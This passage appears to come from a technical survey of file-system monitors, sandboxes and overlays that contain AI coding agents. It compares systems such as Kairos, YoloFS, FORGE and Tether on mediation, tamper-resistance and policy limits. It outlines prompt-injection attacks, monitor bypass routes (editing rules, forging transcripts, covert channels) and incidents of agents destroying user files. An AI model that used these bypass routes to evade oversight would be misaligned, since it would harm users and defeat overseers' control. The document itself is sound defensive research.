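A commit moves a branch's changes down one level. BranchFS collects the changed files and markers, applies the deletions, and then copies the changed files into the parent. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from a version that is now out of date. The parent is read-only while branches exist, which prevents the kind of conflict that Alice had over `config.json`. This design also means that BranchFS can't combine useful parts of two attempts. To abort a branch, BranchFS deletes its upper layer and leaves the parent and the other branches unchanged.

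BranchFS can hold changes back, but it has no policy about which changes are acceptable. An accompanying Python library commits a branch when the attempt succeeds, for example because its tests pass, and aborts it when the attempt fails. The library would commit a fix that passes the tests but also deletes an unrelated folder. A monitor built on BranchFS would still need a rule or a person to decide whether to commit a branch.

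An abort also reverses only file changes. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that it cannot recall messages already sent over the network, and they leave holding such messages back to future work. A password sent out during an attempt therefore stays exposed. AgentFS has the same limitation. Turso says the agent "can read everything" but also describes the result as complete isolation, which is accurate only for writes to the working folder. To keep a secret from the agent, either system would need a check that refuses the read, hides the file or alters its contents.

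## Does every file access pass through the monitor, and can the agent alter it?

A FUSE program receives only the requests that go through its mount. If Alice put an overlay on her project but let the agent open the rest of her home directory directly, the overlay's rules wouldn't protect those other files. Zhong and colleagues therefore require a file system for agents to check every operation on every file the agent can access, and to prevent the agent from bypassing or disabling the checks. A file system can't meet that requirement alone, because something else has to block other routes to the files.

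### Closing the other routes

Isolation limits which files the agent can reach, but it doesn't check what the agent does with them. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a small virtual machine for coding agents on a Mac. The virtual machine shares the user's current folder directly with the agent, and the paper acknowledges that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. The paper lists logging file activity inside the virtual machine as future work.

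Isolation also has to cover more than files. In *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for AI agents runs each command in a sandbox that contains only the permitted paths. The sandbox also sends all network traffic through a proxy, blocks messages to processes on the host, and clears the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Any program that the command starts inherits these limits. Blocking messages also helps control file access, because the agent might otherwise get a process outside the sandbox to open files that the agent can't open itself.

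YoloFS takes a different approach and serves as the agent's entire file tree, so every path the agent can name leads to the monitor.

### The boundary around Kairos

In Kairos, Hempel and colleagues run the agent in a virtual machine that has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. The agent and everything it starts can affect the outside through three channels:

| Channel | How it works | What the monitor does |
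|---|---|---|
| Files | The virtual machine uses a host folder through an interface called virtio-fs | Checks each operation and stages changes |
| Network | A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy, which decrypts it | Checks each request, but always releases those to the model's provider |
| Terminal | A direct connection carries the user's task in and the agent's reply out | Records the exchange but does not hold it back |

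A FUSE program on the host presents the overlay of the user's working directory, and virtio-fs shares this view with the virtual machine. When a script deletes a project file, the request goes through the virtual machine's kernel to the FUSE program, which performs the deletion on the overlay. Hempel and colleagues say that a user-space process on the host carries out every file operation, so when they call the FUSE program a passthrough, they don't seem to mean the kernel mode in which reads and writes skip it.

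Because the monitor handles these requests, it doesn't need to know which tools the agent has, and it works with closed-source agents, which only the vendor can modify.

Hempel and colleagues use a simple model to derive Kairos's three guarantees: every outside effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Each operation that crosses the boundary is an event, and the events in order form a trace, σ. The monitor releases, refuses or defers each outgoing effect. The effects that outsiders can observe form a second sequence, obs(σ), and the monitor adds an effect to it only on release. A refused effect therefore never enters obs(σ), and a deferred one stays out unless it is later released. The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent behaves or on whether the monitor's decisions are good.

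It depends on three assumptions. The listed channels must be the only ones, the company that provides the model must not be working with the attacker, and the host, the isolation layer and the monitor must all work correctly. The assumption about channels is nearly the same as the first guarantee, but Kairos makes it plausible by using a virtual machine, which has only a few exits that an engineer can list, whereas an ordinary Linux process can make several hundred kinds of system call.

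The published attack tests provide evidence about the policy, but not about whether every file access passes through the monitor or whether the agent can alter it. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they have no real files or virtual machine boundary. Hempel and colleagues replaced the boundary with an adapter that turns each simulated tool call into an event, and they ran the real file channel only to measure its speed. The case for complete coverage therefore rests on the design.

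### What Kairos leaves outside

The monitor does not check access to the virtual machine's own root file system, which holds the agent's installed tools, temporary files and credentials. This is sensible for anything that matters only inside the virtual machine, because damage there does the user little harm. But if the agent can read its credentials freely, only the network check can prevent it from sending them outside. SideKernel keeps the agent's login credentials out of the virtual machine and supplies them through a proxy.

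Hempel and colleagues also exclude escape from the virtual machine, covert channels (which hide information in, for example, the timing of requests), attacks that only stop the system from working, and harm done by the text of the agent's reply. A file that the monitor permitted can still do harm later, when a trusted program acts on it.

For files in the shared folder, Kairos meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, as long as the isolation holds. An overlay that a user mounts on one folder without isolating the agent does not meet this requirement.

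### Coverage at the tool interface

Many monitors for agents check tool calls instead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FORGE, built to enforce rules about where information came from. FORGE inserts code at the points where an agent framework calls the model or runs a tool. This code records each message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to later ones it may have influenced. Before a tool runs, FORGE checks the call against the user's rules and the graph.

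Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, then a confidential internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Sending an email is normally harmless, but in the graph this one depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, and a rule can forbid that combination. A file system would receive only the two ordinary read requests, with no information about the email.

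Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE blocks every action that its rules deny, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that the recorded facts correctly describe the actions and their dependencies. Both conditions depend on where the developers have inserted the instrumentation code. If an agent's program opens a network connection or writes output by a route that they have not instrumented, the guarantee does not hold.

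Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent office tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent's tools return. The baseline agent already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. When they counted only attacks that took effect, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining successes involved the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check.

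These results provide little evidence about coverage, because every action in AgentDojo is a call to a declared tool. Hempel and colleagues say that existing benchmarks in general present actions this way, so no published comparison measures what a boundary monitor catches that a tool-level monitor misses. They regard the two as complementary because a tool-level monitor has more information about each action, while a boundary monitor covers more actions.

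Another way to test coverage is to count the routes directly. *Governed MCP* (2026) did this with a program that lists every route by which an agent can act on an experimental operating system for agents. The program found 59 routes, 43 of which had a check. The author withdrew an earlier claim that all of 123 routes were covered. Complete mediation still held for the declared tools, but six routes through system calls remained open. An overlay's developers could do the same kind of count for the boundary around their own system.

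### When someone forgets a check

The guarantee in Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, has a similar condition. Khan tested six frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. If every tool waits for that release, the following hold:

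- An action that needs approval does not happen before the decision.
- A rejected action never happens.
- No action happens twice because the framework repeated a step.
- Nothing further from a cancelled run takes effect.

The "if" is the condition that Anderson called always being invoked. Khan describes several ways to satisfy it:

| How actions reach SoundGate | Enforced by | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
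| Developers wrap each tool so that it asks first | Convention | Any tool that someone forgets to wrap |
| A checker searches the code for unwrapped calls | Best-effort analysis | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other people's libraries |
| The tool can connect only to SoundGate | The kernel | Files, messages between local processes, shared memory |
| The kernel also refuses file writes, local connections and shared memory | The kernel | File reads, when the rules allow writing in one work folder |

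With wrappers alone, a tool that someone forgot to wrap acts without permission, and possibly nobody notices. If the kernel also restricts access, the same tool gets an error the first time someone uses it, so the mistake shows up as a broken feature. Saltzer and Schroeder described this advantage of fail-safe defaults.

The gap for reads matters little for the emails and payments that Khan mainly wanted to control, but it matters a great deal for an agent with access to Alice's private keys, because nobody can undo a read. An overlay covers reads by design, at least when a program opens the file.

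### Can the agent change the monitor?

Li and colleagues used Anderson's criteria to assess eleven kinds of defence. Four work through the text the model receives, including methods that train the model to rank some instructions above others. All four failed on tamper-proofing because untrusted text can override them, so Li and colleagues conclude that a reference monitor cannot be implemented in the prompt. The seven defences outside the model all passed on tamper-proofing and on being impossible to bypass, though Li and colleagues add that this holds only for the paths a defence covers.

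A monitor that runs outside the model is still vulnerable if the agent can reach it. If the FUSE program and its list of rules belong to Alice's account, the agent can stop the program and edit the rules unless a sandbox prevents it. Editing the rules is the greater danger, because stopping the program would only make file access fail.

Kairos avoids this by keeping the monitor, the policy and the staged changes on the host, where the agent cannot control them through any channel from the virtual machine. Even if the agent took over the virtual machine's kernel, it would still be inside the virtual machine. In YoloFS, the agent and the monitor share one kernel, which identifies processes on the agent's side and rejects their attempts to change rules, approve requests or commit changes. Both designs seem adequate against an agent that uses ordinary operations, but YoloFS has no second barrier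 if the shared kernel has a serious flaw.

The part of FORGE that intercepts calls runs inside the agent's software. Palumbo and colleagues treat that part as trusted, and their guarantee does not cover policies that let the agent change FORGE's rules or the state of its processes.

The monitor's records also need protection from the agent. Li and colleagues found that coding agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify, so a transcript is poor evidence of what an agent did. An agent's tools can't modify a log that the monitor writes on the host.

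### What someone would have to verify

For an overlay on the host with the agent in a virtual machine, the parts that Anderson's size requirement covers include:

- the host's kernel, which runs the monitor and controls the real files
- the isolation layer, including the code that carries file requests out of the virtual machine
- the FUSE program and the overlay, which have to match each request to the right file and keep the lower layer unchanged
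- the policy store and the code that applies the rules
- the program that commits staged changes to the real files.

Hempel and colleagues accept that a reference monitor should be small enough to validate. They assume that the monitor is small and tamper-proof, and they present no proof or audit of the code. YoloFS consists of about 2,700 lines of C in the kernel and 8,000 lines of Rust outside it. A reviewer could read it all, but the C code depends on the rest of the Linux kernel behaving correctly.

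Li and colleagues grade sandboxes on the host as fully verifiable, meaning that someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson also wanted someone to be able to check the mechanism, so their grades can give a more favourable impression than his standard would.

### Proofs about parts of the system

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, define a contract that lists which network, file and program-execution effects an agent may cause. They prove that a monitor enforcing the contract permits only sequences of effects that satisfy it, whatever the agent does, and they checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem assumes that every effect reaches the monitor before it happens. They state that Lean does not check whether a real deployment intercepts every effect.

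A proof about a model of a program may not hold for the program that people run. The proofs in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) assume that the running software matches the formal model. The paper reports testing part of that assumption with more than 70,000 random instruction sequences and finding no disagreement.

Khan went further in testing the running code. Khan proved the safety properties on a model of the part of SoundGate that decides whether to release an action, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and again found no disagreement. The work uncovered two errors that earlier testing had missed, one of which could release the same action twice. This is a good reason to verify even a small monitor. But Khan still has to trust the compiler, the standard library and the operating system, and describes the comparison as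 evidence rather than proof that the program matches the model.

All of this work makes the decision logic more trustworthy but assumes complete mediation. For an overlay, mediation depends on the kernel and the isolation layer, which are the largest parts of the system and the hardest to verify.

### A kernel small enough to prove

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) argues that the usual combination of operating system kernel, container software and proxies is too large to verify and has a long record of escapes. Alhindi's alternative is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that the code matches its specification and that a component can read or change only what it has permission to. The proofs apply to particular configurations and assume that the hardware works and the system starts correctly. They do not cover information leaks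 through timing.

A program on seL4 gets no rights from the account it runs under. It can use an object only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that includes rights to the object. An agent running as Alice therefore doesn't inherit everything Alice can do. Alhindi put each agent and each tool in a separate compartment and gave each agent capabilities only for the tools it needed.

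On two parts of AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, and the kernel still stopped 73% of the attacks. These are best-case figures, because Alhindi chose each agent's capabilities from the benchmark's solution to the task. A user who had to choose before knowing the task would probably grant more capabilities.

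The prototype itself is not verified. It ran on an emulator, in a configuration the proofs don't cover, and relies on unverified drivers, tool programs and set-up code. It controls tool calls and messages between agents, so an overlay for a user's files would still have to be written and verified. Most agent software also can't run directly on seL4. Alhindi suggests running it in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, which would lose some of the guarantees.

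Even a fully verified version would have let some attacks through, because every attack that succeeded against the restricted agents used only functions that the user's task required. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient.

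## What can a file-access rule not anticipate?

In Alhindi's tests, no rule written in advance could distinguish the attacker's payment from the user's. File-access rules have the same weakness. They too are written before the agent starts, and whether an access is right may depend on things that come up later or never reach the file system.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Part of this limit long predates AI agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Such a monitor can't use information about other possible runs or what the program will do later, and it must reject any bad run after a finite number of steps.

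Schneider proved that a monitor with these restrictions can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and Γ for the set of runs that obey the rule. Γ is a safety property if

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Every run that breaks the rule reaches a point where the rule is broken no matter how the run continues. The monitor has to act before that point.

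Access control rules, such as "the agent may not open Alice's private key", are safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce it with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", by refusing every send in the second state. This rule would be useless for a coding agent, because the harness has to send what the agent reads to the model.

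Information flow, however, can't be judged from a single run, because whether a secret influenced a message depends on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless runs. Schneider points out that the strictest rule, which permits no runs, also prevents every violation.

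### Suppressing an action and performing it later

Real monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed the edit automaton, a model of a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. They proved that an edit automaton can enforce more rules in this way than a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program.

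Suppose Alice lets the agent delete an old settings file only if it also writes a replacement. If the agent deletes the old file first, it breaks the rule until it writes the new one. The rule isn't a safety property, because a later step can repair the violation. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either refuse the deletion, which blocks legitimate work, or allow it and risk that the replacement never comes. An edit automaton suppresses the deletion, reports success to the agent, and carries out both steps once the agent writes the new file.

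Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. They call such rules infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is valid, as a series of completed transactions does.

An overlay can stage writes and deletions and decide later whether to apply them. Staging doesn't work for actions that need a response from outside. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the answer, and then decide whether to send it. Reading a file is similar in that the agent needs the contents before it can go on, so the monitor has to decide at once.

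In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) reaches the corresponding result for agents' tool calls. A gate that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose permitted histories it can recognise from the state it keeps. Ray's example of a rule it can't enforce is that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. The gate can't retract a payment once it goes out, but blocking the payment would also block a run that would have obeyed the rule by confirming it later.

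These theorems describe what a monitor can do if it can tell whether an action is bad, an assumption Ray makes explicit. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on recognising personal information, which in practice only a fallible judge can do. With files, it is usually hardest to judge whether the task needs the access.

### Rules that are too loose or too tight

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse and found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of them. They give examples of policies that were too loose and others that were too tight, but don't say how many there were of each.

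Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project. This is convenient for programming, but projects also contain files that have little to do with the code. Under such policies, agents overwrote credential files, changed the security settings of the user's editor and discarded the user's uncommitted work.

A strict rule can also fail because it blocks work the user wants done, and the user turns it off. One Cursor user wanted the agent to remove duplicate files, but delete protection stopped it, so the user disabled the protection. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection would presumably have prevented this, but it had no setting that allowed the clean-up without allowing every other deletion.

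The sandboxing tools that harnesses use make such adjustments harder. Docker and Bubblewrap fix the set of visible files when the agent starts, and changing that set requires a new sandbox. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a running program add restrictions but never remove them. If the agent needs another folder halfway through a task, the user has to restart it with a looser policy. Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance do not suit agents, whose needs depend on the task. The reports support this conclusion for the policies that harnesses actually had, though better rules might have prevented some of the failures.

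### One write under two tasks

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's system calls and asks a language model about those that no fixed rule covers. The paper gives `~/.bashrc`, a list of commands that the shell runs whenever it starts, as an example of a file for which no fixed rule gives the right answer. People edit it for ordinary reasons, but it also attracts attackers because anything in it will run again later.

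Suppose one user asks an agent to add a folder to the PATH, the list of places where the shell looks for programs. The usual way to do this is to append a line to `~/.bashrc`. Another user asks an agent to update a project's README, and during the work something tries to append a line to the same file. The two possible rules do as follows:

| Rule for `~/.bashrc` | Task: add a folder to the PATH | Task: update the README |
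|---|---|---|
| Allow writes | The task succeeds | The unwanted line goes in |
| Refuse writes | The task fails | The file stays as it was |

Checking the text of the new line would help in some cases. AgentBouncer's language model received the file's path but not the text, and 5 of 20 attacks that put malicious code into this file succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the model the text, which a FUSE program receives anyway if writes go through it. But the text alone isn't enough to judge a line that adds a folder to the PATH, because the first user asked for that line and the same line would be suspicious in the second task.

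A user could write a separate rule for each task, which would work here as long as the task didn't change. If the README has to include diagrams, the agent may install a program to draw them, and the installer may add its own folder to the PATH. The second user would then have a legitimate reason for the write, though nobody had one when the task began.

### Paths and bytes without purposes

Hempel and colleagues call the general problem a semantic gap. A tool-level policy can refer to the tool and the role of each argument, so it could, for example, let an agent share a document only with a recipient the user named. At the boundary of Kairos's virtual machine, the same action is a file operation or a network request. A policy there can refer to a path or destination and the values in the request, so it can express only some of the rules that a tool-level policy can.

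Schneider noted in 2000 that operating system concepts such as files are a coarse basis for deciding the minimum access a program needs. Rules based on such concepts often only approximate what people want.

Approximation makes a monitor block some harmless actions as well as allow some harmful ones. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs each of an agent's commands on a disposable overlay, traces its system calls, and commits the changes only if the rules permit everything the command did. In the paper's tests, the monitor wrongly stopped some agents that had searched a whole disk for a piece of text. The search program opens every file it can, including secret ones, and the system calls don't show whether the agent wanted their contents. The monitor treated the search as reading secrets and blocked what the agents did next.

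A file-access rule also can't catch a harmful edit to a file that the agent is supposed to edit. If the task is to fix a login page, the agent must change the login code, and weakening that code involves the same file operations as repairing it. A stricter path rule wouldn't help, because it would forbid the repair as well. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the recorded agent runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another require someone or something to interpret content, and they conclude that no monitor based on formal rules can handle these runs.

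### Where the data came from

Many useful rules are about where data came from rather than where it is stored. Alice may be happy for the agent to upload a status report, but not one that contains the company's inventory. A rule about the report's path can't distinguish the two, because the path stays the same if the agent copies the inventory into the report.

Tether handles this case by labeling every file and updating the labels as data move between files. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive spreadsheet over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the spreadsheet's label. The label also carries over when the data pass through temporary files.

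Tracking gets much harder when the data pass through the model. The model may summarise a document, translate it or combine it with something else, and nothing outside the model records which source each word came from. Monitors can handle this in two ways, each with a drawback.

The cautious approach is to assume that whatever was read influenced whatever was written afterwards. In Tether, a file's label passes to the agent when the agent reads it, and then to anything the agent writes. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes data flowed between them, even if the script ignored what it read. This is a stricter substitute of the kind Schneider described. It misses few real flows, but after the agent has read one sensitive file, much of its later work counts as sensitive. Hempel and colleagues considered propagating all labels this way and concluded that Kairos would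 have to defer nearly everything after the first untrusted read.

They compare values instead. Kairos keeps a list of values from trusted sources, such as the address in the user's request, and treats a value in a later action as trusted if it matches one of them after removing spaces and differences in capitals. It also searches outgoing data for pieces of text from sensitive files. This causes far fewer false alarms, but it fails in several ways:

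- If the agent rephrases a trusted value, Kairos no longer recognises it and defers a legitimate action.
- If the agent rephrases sensitive data, Kairos no longer recognises them either, and may release them.
- If an attacker supplies a value identical to a trusted one, Kairos treats it as trusted.
- If the agent moves sensitive data to a different file before reading them, the sensitivity declared for the original path doesn't follow.

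The second failure is the most serious, because it causes a leak rather than a delay. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values, even when it obeys an attacker. Their claims about the quality of Kairos's decisions depend on this assumption.

### Refusing whatever the policy cannot vouch for

One way to deal with all these gaps is to refuse anything doubtful. Hempel and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this using AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection. Palumbo and colleagues also used it, as did Alhindi. According to *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark contains 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals, spread over simulated applications such as an office workspace and Slack. A typical user task is to count the day's appointments, and a typical attacker goal is to receive a security code by email.

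Each of the 629 attack tests combines a user task with an attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of these tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.

In these tests, Kairos's policy vouched for an action if it passed two checks. The values that steer the action, such as the recipient of an email, had to come from a trusted source, and any sensitive data in it had to have clearance for the destination. Kairos normally defers the remaining actions and lets a language model decide them. For the strict test, Hempel and colleagues switched this off and refused all of them:

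| Configuration (agent: GPT-4.1) | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos with deferral | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Refusing everything doubtful, rather than deferring it, halved the number of completed tasks with no measurable gain in security. The attack success rate was already down to 2.7% with deferral, and refusal changed it by no more than the normal variation between runs.

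The loss was large even though the policy could approve 83% of the actions in attack-free runs, because refusing a single necessary action can make a task fail. If a task needed four actions and each independently had an 83% chance of release, the agent would complete it only 47% of the time. Almost all of the doubtful actions were also legitimate, and the language model refused just one when it reviewed them in the attack-free runs.

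This is the best measurement so far of what a rule can't anticipate, but it didn't test file rules. The policy had information about which argument of each simulated tool named the destination. A policy with only paths and bytes would have less information, so it might have to refuse more often. However, coding agents do much of their work in one folder, which a simple rule can cover.

The security finding also rests on narrower evidence than the utility finding. Hempel and colleagues report the strict test only for AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses the same wording against every defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends the benchmark with attacks that a language model rewrites over six rounds to get past a particular defence. Such an attack can try to get the model that reviews doubtful actions to approve them. Because a strict monitor has no such model, strictness might add some security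 against a determined attacker after all.

### Static rules on a coding agent

Joos and Pradel describe a run in which fixed rules were both too loose and too strict. An agent working on a programming task had access to a tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checked patches, as described, but also deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. AgentSpec, an earlier defence that compares tool calls with handwritten rules, had no rule that matched the call, so the deletion went ahead. AgentSpec also blocked seven harmless calls, including some that ran Python scripts or edited source files.

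Across 340 attacks, AgentSpec reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 28.82%. It blocked every attack of one type, but only because a broad rule blocked all use of Python, which programming agents need all the time. When there was no attack, AgentSpec blocked about a quarter of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 63.53% of its tasks, compared with 71.47% for an agent with no defence.

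The example is mixed evidence about file systems. AgentSpec checks the text of tool calls, which did not reveal the attack. A file-level rule protecting system files would have stopped the deletion, whichever tool caused it, without blocking Python.

Joos and Pradel also tested fixed rules at the level of system calls. They removed the language model from AgentBouncer and allowed only what its 60 general permissions covered, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The 60 permissions did not include writing to the project, so the agent couldn't save its own work. Most people writing a policy for a programming agent would start with that permission, so it is unfair to fixed rules to compare this result with the one for Kairos, which was less severe.

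### Where fixed rules work well

If an agent should never touch a file, a user can write a rule to protect it without predicting what the agent will do. Alice can forbid access to her private SSH key without considering which tasks she will assign or how an attack might proceed. The ban is also a safety property, so a monitor that receives every request to open the file can enforce it exactly.

Kairos's policy first checks whether the operator has explicitly forbidden an action. If so, no later decision by a person or a model can release it. Hempel and colleagues left such bans out of their tests, because writing a ban for a known attack would have guaranteed a good result. Their figures therefore don't measure how much a few well-chosen bans would add.

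Tether provides better evidence. Sistla and colleagues wrote one set of 24 rules for two benchmarks of realistic programming and administration work. For each task, they set only the file labels and the lists of permitted paths and hosts, based on the task's description and without information about the attacks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the runs it could fully trace, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Sistla and colleagues also proved in Lean that, under these rules, data labelled "secret" never reach the agent, provided that Tether interprets the system calls correctly.

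Different defaults help explain why Tether has a false alarm rate of 4.7% while utility halved in the strict Kairos test. Tether's rules are strict about labelled files and hosts but allow whatever they don't mention, whereas strict Kairos refuses whatever it can't trace to a trusted source. Refusing by default seems practical in a small area, such as a folder of keys, but likely to lose too much utility when applied to everything an agent does.

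Some of Tether's success also depends on someone reading each task and setting the labels and lists, which an ordinary user might not do. The researchers refined the rules by testing them on recorded benchmark runs, so the rules may fit these benchmarks better than new work. The 344 attacks exclude any that involved background processes, databases or harmful content in a permitted file. Even so, 50 of the 74 false alarms came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't mentioned, and some of these edits were a normal part of installing software.

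A short list of bans also protects only what is on it. If a log file that Alice has forgotten about contains a password, the agent can read it there. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in listing prohibitions instead of permissions. Few files are off limits for every task. An agent that has to copy code to a server over SSH needs the key to log in, so a ban on reading the key will break that task unless a program outside the agent's reach uses the key for it.

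## Can the user decide the accesses that no rule foresaw?

If the agent tries to open the SSH key while Alice is at her computer, she can decide whether to allow it, because she knows whether she asked it to copy code to a server. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues designed after studying the 290 reports, prompts the user for such decisions as they come up. It also stages the agent's changes so that the user can review them at the end. YoloFS is a kernel file system with a control program in user space, so its experiments test prompting and review, but not a FUSE implementation of them. A FUSE program could use much the same scheme, since it can also keep a caller waiting for the user's answer.

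### Asking about one file at a time

Each path has one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading and running | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes |
| Write-ask | Yes | Ask the user |
| Read-only | Yes | No |
| Ask | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Deny | No | No |

A user needs only a few rules, because a path takes its policy from the nearest folder above it that has one. Alice could set her project to "allow", leave the rest of her home directory at its default, "ask", and set one password file inside the project to "deny". Landlock can't express that last exception, because it has no way to forbid a file inside a folder that it already allows (YoloFS, *Design and implementation*).

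Suppose a build script now tries to read the SSH key. The kernel suspends the thread that made the request and sends the control program the path, the operation and the name of the process. Alice can allow or deny the access, and she can tell YoloFS to remember her answer. If she doesn't answer within a time limit, YoloFS denies the access. A remembered answer becomes a rule for that file or a folder above it, and the rule carries over to later sessions on the same project. Alice can change or delete the rule at any time, but the agent can't do either, and it can't answer its own requests.

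This scheme handles `~/.bashrc`, for which no fixed rule was right. With "write-ask" on that file, Alice can approve the new line when she asked for a change to the PATH and refuse it when she asked for a new README. This works only if each answer applies once. If she has YoloFS save her approval from the PATH task, the same line will be written without a prompt during the README task.

After each command, the control program also gives the agent a list of the accesses that YoloFS refused and the files that changed. The agent then has less reason to mistake a rule's refusal for a fault than if it saw only "Permission denied".

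### Staging and the journal

Changes don't need a prompt in the same way, because YoloFS stages all of them. Its upper layer keeps the contents of changed files in one flat folder, under numbers instead of names. The overlays described earlier mirror the folder tree, so they have to copy a file just to rename it. In YoloFS, a separate map in the kernel's memory, the override tree, links each changed path to a numbered file, a place in the real file system, or nothing. The kernel adds a record to a journal whenever the map changes.

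Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

| What the agent's program does | What the map holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Empties `a/x` | `a/x` is numbered file 1 |
| Writes new text to `a/x` | No change, because the text goes straight into file 1 |
| Deletes `a/y` | `a/y` is nothing |
| Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` is file 1, and `a/x` is nothing |
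| Creates a folder `c` | `c` is number 2, an empty folder |
| Moves `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` is the real folder `a`, with the changes above |

The real folder is still intact after all six steps, and YoloFS has not copied `z`. For the review, the control program replays the journal and compares the result with the real files. Alice learns that `a` has become `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has changed. This net result is shorter than the list of steps but omits some of them, such as that the program deleted the old `y` and put a rewritten `x` in its place.

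Alice can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged. The review also lists any new rules and the accesses that YoloFS denied or asked about. It doesn't list reads that a rule allowed, so Alice can't tell from it which of her project's files the agent opened.

### Going back to an earlier state

One set of staged changes isn't enough if the agent runs fifty commands and the thirtieth does damage, so YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by putting a marker in the journal. After each marker, the first write to a staged file goes to a new copy, which preserves the earlier version. To return to a snapshot, the control program replays the records that led up to its marker and gives the kernel the resulting map.

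When the agent goes back to an earlier state, the journal adds a marker and keeps the abandoned records. The agent can therefore return to the later state if it went back by mistake, and the user can still examine what the agent undid. In file systems such as ZFS, rolling back to a snapshot discards everything after it, including the evidence of what went wrong.

The agent may go back, but not commit, on its own. Going back affects only staged files, so the worst outcome is lost work, which can be recovered.

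### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would use this ability. They wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. For example, a "lint" command, which should only check code for errors, deleted source files, and a clean-up script removed the README. In three projects the destructive code was in a single readable script. In five the command reached it through a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts, and in three it was in a compiled program without source code. The agent with YoloFS was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received a list of the changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage.

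| Agent | Undid the damage | Asked the user | Let the damage stand | Never ran the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 0 | 3 (still staged) | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen even when it could have read the script first. With YoloFS, it noticed that the lint command had deleted two files, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", and restored the previous snapshot.

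The agent undid the damage in two of the three projects where a readable script caused it and in two of the three where a compiled program did, so how well the damage was hidden made no visible difference. This supports the argument for checking effects instead of commands, since a list of deleted files is equally clear whatever deleted them.

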